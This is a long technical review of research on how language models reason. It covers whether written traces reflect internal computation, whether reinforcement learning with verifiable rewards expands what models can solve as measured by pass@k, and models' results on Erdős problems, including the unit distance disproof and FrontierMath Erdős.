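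Even the model trained on clean traces reached some correct answers through faulty derivations. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and for 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct arithmetic and no obvious slips but used the wrong quantity in some step. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process leading to the answer but not a faithful explanation of it, which fits these results.

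It remains unclear why mismatched traces helped so much in mazes and not at all in word problems. Answer length may be part of the reason. A word problem's answer is a single number, which leaves the model almost no room to compute whatever the trace left out, while a maze route takes many tokens and the model can keep computing as it writes them. But the model trained on routes alone also wrote long answers, and it solved only 10.0% of the mazes, so something in the form of the mismatched traces must account for the remaining 73 points. Together, the two results rule out both the claim that any text in the right style is enough and the claim that a useful trace must make sense.

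### Search that leaves no text

The commentary account requires that a model can search without writing. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model designed to reason this way. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, can send its internal state through the same block of layers many times before it produces a token. If P is the first two layers, R the four-layer block that repeats, and C the last two layers with the output stage, then for a question x

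h₀ = P(x), hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁), pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

where softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities. Huginn's developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so C had learned to read the state after any of them. Each pᵢ is therefore what the model would have answered if it had stopped at step i. In most models, the last layers have no such training, and reading an intermediate state takes guesswork.

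Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions with four options each, in 25 orders, and read its probabilities at each of 30 steps. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three steps in a row, and another later led for at least three in a row and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

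In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The paper compares this with a chance level of 25%, but its breakdown lists only the three wrong options, so one in three is the fairer baseline. The 72% rate is still far above that. The new choice was correct in 52% of reversals.

Cases with a backtrack had 34% higher accuracy than the others. Since the option adopted last is the final answer, cases with a backtrack were right about 52% of the time. If the 34% is relative, the others were right about 39% of the time. This does not establish that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, because the comparison is between different cases and Cui and Ye did not block backtracking to see whether accuracy would fall.

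Making the questions harder by using plausible wrong options instead of obviously wrong ones increased the number of steps the model's probabilities took to settle by 54%. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities never settled.

The experiment shows that a model can make tentative choices and reverse them without writing any text, at least when the options are given in advance. Building a solution from scratch is a larger task because the model also has to produce the candidates. Huginn's design also matters because it lets the model repeat layers. With 30 repetitions, a question goes through 2 + 30 × 4 + 2 = 124 layers before the first token. An ordinary reasoning model cannot repeat its layers for a harder problem, so it has to write more text.

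An ordinary model may still hold information that it does not write down. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* examined this with ChainSearch, a six-number version of Countdown whose traces contain an explicit command to backtrack. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model on these traces and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity. One kind of classifier predicted whether the current numbers could still reach the target, and another predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

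The classifiers for the final answer did better than chance from early in the trace. By its end they reached an AUROC of about 0.94, meaning they would rank a random successful trace above a random failed one about 94% of the time. The working account would predict this rise, although by the end the trace itself may already record a success.

Even people can find it hard to judge whether the target is still reachable. The paper gives 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as numbers that cannot make 425, but 450 − 3 × 10 + 50 ÷ 10 = 425. If a program computed the labels exactly, as the paper describes, the error affects only this example.

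The researchers then pushed the model's activity in the direction associated with being right. This might be expected to help if the model used that signal to guide its search. In one of the better results, the push corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. In another setting, it corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Even directions optimized to make correct answers more likely brought no consistent gain. The confidence signal described earlier influenced when models stopped, but it also had little effect on accuracy.

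So a classifier can extract information that the model doesn't necessarily use. The failure doesn't prove that the model ignores this information, because a push in a single direction may be too crude to improve a search. The ChainSearch signal is weak evidence for a hidden search that the trace only describes.

### Which tasks need the written search

The same large model can behave quite differently on easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the 671-billion-parameter May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. At points throughout each trace, they predicted the final answer by applying a classifier to the model's activity, by forcing the model to answer, and by giving another model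 only the text so far.

On the recall questions, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed a choice. R1's internal confidence in an answer was over 90% before it wrote anything about what "New World Order" meant. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the trace grew.

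Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast accuracy rose for the classifier and for the reader of the text. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss, the two figures were closer, 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its text on hard questions may also have lagged behind its internal state.

Backtracking was more common when the model was unsure. In 215 of 522 traces on the recall test, R1 was at least 90% sure of its answer from start to finish. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracks made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. Such steps were only about twice as common in the other traces, so a fair number seem to be habit, although the paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal belief shifted a great deal.

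On the recall test, R1's written reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in its internal answer, which suggests that R1 was describing a change that had already happened. For gpt-oss, turning points in the text tended to come before the shift, as if the writing had caused it. Both patterns changed when the researchers chose different thresholds, so the timing doesn't settle whether the text or the internal answer changes first.

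A model does not need a written search for questions it can answer from memory or for problems with only a few operations. It may still write one, but the checks and reversals in it are then poor evidence of how the model found the answer. The written search is most likely to be necessary when each step depends on the result of the one before and the chain is too long for a single forward pass. The clearest evidence comes from the long word problems, where accuracy collapsed without relevant steps. The results on science questions suggest the same for much larger models.

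This boundary depends on the model as well as the problem. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of R1 of different sizes on the recall test. The largest held the answer almost from the start, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of its traces. A larger model may therefore already have the answer when it writes out a search that a smaller model would need to find it.

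## Whether learned search solves problems the imitation-trained model could not

Even when a trained model needs its written search to reach an answer, its base model may have been able to write the same search, only less often. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model solve problems its base model could not, or only makes the base model's rare successes frequent. If it only makes them frequent, the model could already produce the solutions after imitation training, and RLVR taught it to find them in fewer attempts.

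### What repeated attempts can settle

Both groups compare pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds. The base model should catch up given enough attempts if training only makes existing successes more frequent, but the trained model should stay ahead if training adds new solutions.

Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k while reducing its coverage, meaning its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 30%. With 14 attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, and with many more it solves both problems while the trained model still solves only one.

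Lucky guesses can inflate coverage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Programming problems are less vulnerable to this, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Giving each model the same number of attempts can also give the RLVR-trained model more computation, since RLVR usually makes traces longer.

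It is hard to define when a model can solve a problem, because the answer depends on how many attempts it gets. With unlimited attempts, a base model would eventually solve everything, so nothing could count as new, but any practical limit is arbitrary. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 1.2% per attempt (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A problem that it solves once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

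### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RLVR adds no new solutions. It compares open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with RLVR-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For programming and images, the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so only the mathematics results compare RLVR-trained models with true base models.

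With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models scored higher than the base models. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but fell behind as k increased.

The starting models solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of a programming test, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that its starting model had missed.

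In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
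| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in coverage came late in training. With 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times by step 450. After step 150, its accuracy kept rising on the training problems but hardly changed on new ones. Some of the loss in coverage may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems, which a developer could avoid by using more of them.

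The same experiment also weakens the claim that base models always score higher at large k. Yue and colleagues trained the base model with six algorithms and tested each version on three sets of problems. The trained model had the higher pass@256 in 10 of the 18 comparisons. Its scores ranged from 2.1 points below the base model's to 1.2 points above, so coverage was roughly unchanged in these runs.

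To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers removed the AIME 2024 problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without reasoning, which left 18, and then read traces by hand. Among the hardest problems the base model still solved, five of the six clear cases included at least one sound solution. The trained model had sound solutions for four of six. So the base model's coverage is not just luck, although these are very few problems.

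One base-model trace that Yue and colleagues present as correct shows how difficult such checks are. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model first got a negative number of people, noted that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt led to the contradiction 900 = 1924, so it tried another approach and got the right answer, 73. The method was sound this time, but the answer was right partly by luck, because the model wrote 1924 − 805 instead of 2024 − 905 and the two errors of 100 canceled out. The trace still shows self-verification and backtracking without any reinforcement learning.

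Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's traces. For two AIME problems, the average probability per token was as high as for the base model's own most typical responses. But an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely choices. In a 1,000-token trace, ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each lower the average probability per token by only about 2%, yet the chance that the base model makes all ten choices is one in ten billion.

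A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept solving clearly more problems than its base model as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew. A small model can therefore learn new solutions from its training text. But R1 had itself learned by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where R1's abilities came from.

### Longer training, harder problems and combined skills

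*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposing view, claiming in its subtitle that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one such prolonged run, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. The run used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight stages.

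The main danger in a long training run is that a model's attempts at a problem become nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to compare. To counter this, NVIDIA's team let an update raise the probability of a successful attempt by up to 40%, while limiting decreases to 20%. They also skipped problems that the model always or never solved. Like DeepSeek's team with R1-Zero, they kept a small penalty for moving away from a reference model and replaced the reference from time to time.

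Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These large gains continued after earlier stages had stalled, but both views predict gains at k = 1. The starting model had also learned from R1's traces, so the run doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add to a model trained only on ordinary text.

The training recipe may affect coverage. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty ten times as strong as NVIDIA's, without replacing the reference, and found that it greatly lowered pass@128 but barely changed pass@1.

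Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted problems from which GRPO learns nothing because every attempt fails. They first sampled up to 256 attempts per training problem to find those the model solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, with a check partway through and a second approach, and the smaller model was trained to imitate them. Next, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to suit the model's current level. They repeated the cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

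Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, but failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved. These counts are approximate because they don't match the reported pass@256 scores for some models.

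This is the clearest expansion at large k in any of these experiments, but reinforcement learning was not its only source. The teacher's solutions added outside knowledge, and Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained only to imitate those solutions. Their starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five starting models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from a later version of R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at its first attempt. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1 solved 52%. The test settings, perhaps the length limit or the answer format, probably lowered the starting scores, and some of the improvement may come from better performance under those settings.

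The average for ordinary RLVR also combines large gains and large losses. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Whether it widens or narrows coverage evidently depends on the model.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) offers another reason to expect new abilities. Its subtitle claims that models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones". Suppose a base model knows eight operations but, when chaining them, applies each one correctly only 30% of the time. It gets all eight right about once in 15,000 attempts, so it has a 1.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per operation, the model succeeds on its first attempt 43% of the time. One could call this a new skill or an old one made reliable,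 but either way the model now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before.

### Borrowing a trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which of a trained model's choices produce its advantage over the base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

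The two models then wrote traces together. At each step, both models predicted the next token from the text so far. If their most likely tokens matched, the program sampled from the base model, and otherwise it used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet pass@1 reached 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. In three pairs of models on the easier MATH-500 test, the same method recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain.

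Each token taken from the trained model becomes part of the text that the base model continues. With these replacements, traces averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504. So the base model can carry on a long search once the trained model has redirected it at certain points.

In one example, from AIME 2025, the task is to count the integer pairs (x, y), with both values between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. The base model could find both families, but it failed all 16 attempts, sometimes by adding the two counts to get 118. With token replacement, one trace also reached 118. The base model's most likely next token would have begun a new heading, but the trained model's "Wait" replaced it. The base model then wrote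 most of the check, found that both families contain (0, 0), and answered 117.

"Wait" does not always correct a trace. In a problem about a rhombus, a borrowed "Wait" led to a correct doubt about whether the diagonals lay on the axes, but the rest of the trace still relied on that assumption and reached a wrong answer.

To find out how much of the gain comes from particular words, Zhang and colleagues also changed the base model's traces in simpler ways.

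| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Token replacement | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at headings that follow a formula | 4.48% | 20.83% |

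The trained model consistently opened with "Alright", and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain, probably by steering the base model toward text in which people think aloud. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. The third row shows that little of this comes from replacing random sampling with a firm choice, so the trained model's particular choices matter.

Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" made the model worse. One rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 traces with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per trace, so frequent reconsideration is not harmful in itself, and it helps when the model has something to reconsider.

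The base model's uncertainty predicts well where the two models differ. A classifier using only information from the base model identified the tokens with the largest differences with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.98, but the base model did not make the right choice at those tokens.

The paper's subtitle refers to "a few decisions", but 4% of a long trace is about 250 tokens. In the successful traces Zhang and colleagues examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. Many of the replacements are probably irrelevant. The experiment shows that the important decisions are among the 250 tokens, but not how many there are.

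### Higher coverage from the same two models

Zhang and colleagues then gave each method up to 256 attempts per problem.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model when each had 256 attempts per problem. It caught up much sooner when they had equal token budgets, because its traces were half as long. With about 416,000 tokens per problem, the trained model made 64 attempts and solved 51.9% of problems, while the base model made 128 attempts and solved 52.5%.

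Token replacement kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy and solved more problems than either model at k = 256. Randomly choosing one of the two models for each whole trace, with the odds set to match token replacement's pass@1, reached only 61.45%. The choices learned in training are therefore useful even where the trained model's own attempts have become too uniform for more of them to help. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed the same pattern, with 68.3% for the base model, 66.8% for the trained model and 72.5% for token replacement.

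Token replacement's lead over the trained model is statistically clear but could be as small as 0.8 points, and its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers, so lucky guesses may also have contributed. Token replacement produced more distinct answers per problem than the trained model did, so it had more chances to guess the right one. It also runs both models at every token, so each attempt takes more compute.

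### How training loses solutions

In 16 attempts at a problem, the trained model began in about 3 different ways, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace such losses to "forks in the road" in the training data, where several continuations look equally good and the text follows one without giving a reason.

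In their simplest test, Nguyen and colleagues used chains of variables such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3, with several chains starting from the same variable. Solving forward from the shared variable requires picking a chain before it is clear which one leads to the target, while solving backward from the target avoids that choice. They fine-tuned two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on solutions of each kind.

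With reversed solutions, both models soon reached near-perfect scores at every k. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but scores at larger k rose and then fell. The models had become very confident at the fork, even when they chose the wrong branch. Forward solutions that explained each choice prevented this drop. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the same contrast appeared with RLVR. The cause is the gap that Xiang and colleagues described in printed solutions.

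Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in school mathematics. They trained models on equal numbers of solutions in prose and in computer code. When each problem came with only one kind, the models learned to commit to one method per problem, and coverage fell sharply as training went on. Coverage fell only slightly when each problem came with both kinds.

Forcing the fine-tuned models to start from one of their eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random, restored part of the lost coverage without retraining, and usually worked better than raising the temperature. In larger models that had learned from R1, openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" led to longer traces with more backtracking and better mathematics scores, much as "Alright" did for Qwen3-4B-Base. So a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that training has erased a solution, because the model may still be able to reach it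 from an opening it now rarely samples.

### Sampling the base model differently

If RLVR only makes likely solutions more likely, a better sampling method might achieve the same result without further training. Karan and Du tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using power sampling, which draws whole texts with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the text's probability under the base model. With α = 4, a text that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely to be drawn.

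Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a first token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely texts, while B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. At a temperature of 1/4, A appears 84% of the time. Under power sampling with α = 4, B appears more than 99% of the time, because its single text has a probability of 0.4 and each of A's has only 0.06. Power sampling therefore favors tokens that lead to high-probability continuations.

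A computer cannot list every possible text, so the method approximates these probabilities. It repeatedly rewrites part of the text and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the method with α = 4 and the same length limit as in their other tests. On MATH-500, it improved pass@1 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved slightly fewer problems at least once in eight attempts, 400 compared with 408.

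On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely token. The share of traces without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them got stuck in repetition. A longer limit or other settings might help. But at least on these hard problems, RLVR did more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences. In the integer-pairs example, the base model's most likely next token was a heading, but the useful one was a less likely "Wait".

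### What carries over to larger models

For small open models and ordinary RLVR in mathematics, the evidence suggests that training mostly makes rare successes frequent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one attempt by the trained model did about as well as four by the base model, provided something else picked the right answer from the four. The base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters both caught up with the trained models by 256 attempts, so it would be wrong to say that they could not solve these problems.

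Some trained models exceeded their base model's coverage, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that this coverage is a ceiling. Token replacement also suggests that training can produce useful choices that the trained model's own pass@k does not show. Imitating a few solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning probably raises coverage further.

AIME problems are also unlikely to show a large advantage from learned search, because a base model can solve many of them in a few thousand tokens. The advantage should grow with the number of steps that depend on one another. In the extreme case covered by Wei and Kim's theorem, the search time of a model trained only on shortest paths grows exponentially with the length of the branches. *Stream of Search* found a smaller advantage in Countdown, where the trained models solved some problems that none of the programs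 they learned from had solved.

The crossing points in these experiments are unlikely to be the same for frontier systems. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues' main training run used about 470,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose base model was far larger. A larger base model may already contain more of the solutions, leaving less for RLVR to add. Longer training on more varied problems could add solutions or further narrow the range the model produces. Developers also often combine RLVR with imitation of reasoning traces, as DeepSeek did for R1, and in the small experiments this combination seemed to behave differently from RLVR alone.

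Some of the mechanism should carry over to larger models, because a model of any size needs either an occasional success or outside help before GRPO can learn from a problem. But pass@256 becomes a poor test as problems get harder. If a frontier base model would solve a problem once in a million attempts, 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail, and the result would look the same as if the model could never solve it.

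## Whether learned search finds solutions people would not

A problem that a base model cannot solve may be routine for a mathematician, so comparisons between models cannot show whether learned search finds solutions people would not. Open mathematics problems provide better evidence. Models solved many of these in 2026, and for a few, experts have described how the model's solution compares with what they had tried themselves.

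### Three meanings of "would not find"

The claim that a model found something people would not can mean three different things:

- People had not found it, so no solution was in the literature.
- People would not have found it with the same effort, given how many of them would have worked on it and what they would have tried.
- People could not have found it, however long they worked.

Even the claim that people have not already found a solution needs checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers with solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, did not know about.

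The strongest claim is that learned search finds solutions no person could ever have found. This is almost impossible to establish for a proof that people can read, because if a mathematician can follow every step, it is hard to argue that no mathematician could ever have written it. The serious disagreement is therefore about what people would have found with the same effort.

A model can reach a surprising answer by familiar steps, or prove an expected result by a method nobody had considered. The argument from typicality is mainly about the steps rather than the answer, since it concerns the text a model is likely to write.

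### The unit distance problem

The best-documented case concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. In a grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances, so a large grid has about 6n pairs at distance 1. A squared distance of 5 × 13 = 65 gives 16 neighbors instead of 12, and 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. Each further prime of the form 4k + 1 doubles the number of neighbors, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be much larger. As a result, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially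 better.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The construction starts from the same grid, whose points can stand for the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored in this system, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and these factors produce the many equal distances. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system. The model instead used a fixed set of primes in a sequence of ever larger number systems, where those primes split into more and more factors.

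Each system gives a set of points in a space with f complex coordinates, which the construction then projects onto the plane. In simplified form, suppose there are Aᶠ points, and each is at unit distance from Bᶠ others, with A and B fixed and B greater than 1. The number of pairs is then

½ × Aᶠ × Bᶠ = ½ × n^(1 + log B / log A)

With A = 100 and B = 2, the exponent would be 1.15. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a fully worked-out version of the proof in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed excess over 1 is enough to refute the conjecture.

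### What experts recognized, and what they had tried

*Remarks*, a paper by nine mathematicians, identifies familiar ingredients in the model's proof. The towers of number systems come from work that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s, and coding theorists had already used them to build codes. Arul Shankar called the result a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. The model also made the proof harder than necessary by controlling many primes at once. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime was enough.

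Some of the nine had come close to the solution. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying number systems, but only ones of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

Sawin explains why the natural first attempt is discouraging. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one and taking more and more points gives Erdős's bound again. The choice of system seems not to matter, so there is no apparent reason to try a sequence of systems. A solver who judged this approach by its early results would drop it.

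Most people were also trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. According to Bloom, to succeed, a mathematician would have needed to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to be useful, and know enough of the relevant theory.

People may have had good reason not to look for a counterexample. Suppose an expert thinks the conjecture has a 2% chance of being false, and that a year's search has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample if one exists. The search then has a 0.2% chance of success, which averages to one success per 500 years of such work.

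Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one for about as long as they spent studying the model's solution. She adds that without the model's claim, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble that group. If she is right, people could have found the solution fairly quickly but probably would not have looked for it. However, she already knew the answer when she made this estimate, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

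This case is also the closest to a learned search in a single trace. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and had no added program to search through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues report that it generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. However, OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this success was one of a larger number of attempts.

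According to Shankar, the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample. It went through a great many ideas quickly, but when it reached the crucial one it worked methodically toward the proof, so it did not abandon its promising line too soon.

### Measuring how far away a proof is

Gowers suggests a way to make "with the same effort" more precise. He imagines giving experts hints, coded as briefly as possible, until they can reconstruct the proof. If the shortest sufficient hint has k bits and the experts then need time t, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

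2ᵏ + t

The 2ᵏ is there because experts without the hint could try every sequence of k bits. A 10-bit hint has 1,024 possible values, and a 30-bit hint has about a billion. Hints play the same role here as unlikely steps did in the earlier arithmetic of search.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers proposes these hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
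3. Try number systems of increasing size, but keep the primes bounded.

The hint to look for a counterexample could be expressed in one bit of information, though Gowers would count it as more because it contradicted what nearly everyone believed. The hint to generalize the best construction is standard advice. The last hint came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but probably not make the rest routine.

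The whole sequence seems fairly short to Gowers. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof about a related distance problem would have needed a much longer one, because it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He calls this speculation, and nobody has measured a hint sequence for either proof. Still, the idea makes the dispute about novelty more definite, because a model would have to find proofs with long hint sequences to show an advantage beyond patience and breadth of knowledge.

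### Erdős problems under fixed conditions

The unit distance result was one announced success, and announcements leave out failures. To measure both successes and failures, the research organization Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose difficult and interesting problems from the 652 in his catalog that were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the resulting test of 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A model therefore gets no credit for a flawed proof that it judged correct, but it also gets no credit for a correct argument that it cannot formalize.

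Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of integers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
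| 74: coloring graphs that are nearly two-colorable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide the sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs (the Erdős–Sós conjecture) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The failures do not show that models cannot solve the other problems, because a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, counting solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

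These searches extended beyond a single trace. Astra could run code, delegate work to subagents, consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and test its proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in an earlier benchmark the library and subagents made no difference to accuracy, but Lean gave the model a reliable test that an ordinary trace lacks.

The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is the most striking of the five for the question of ordinary steps. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, for any k up to n. The case k = 3 is easy. If a graph has more than n/2 edges, two of them must share a point, and these form the only tree with three points.

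As Adamczewski and Bloom summarize it, Astra's proof counts one quantity in two ways. Take a graph with m edges, put its n points in some order, and mark a later point that shares an edge with the first. The number of ways to do this is exactly 2m(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers up to n − 1. Now fix a tree with k points. An argument by induction shows that the same number is at most

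C + (k − 2) × n!

where C is zero if the graph does not contain the tree. In that case, 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) × n!, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree.

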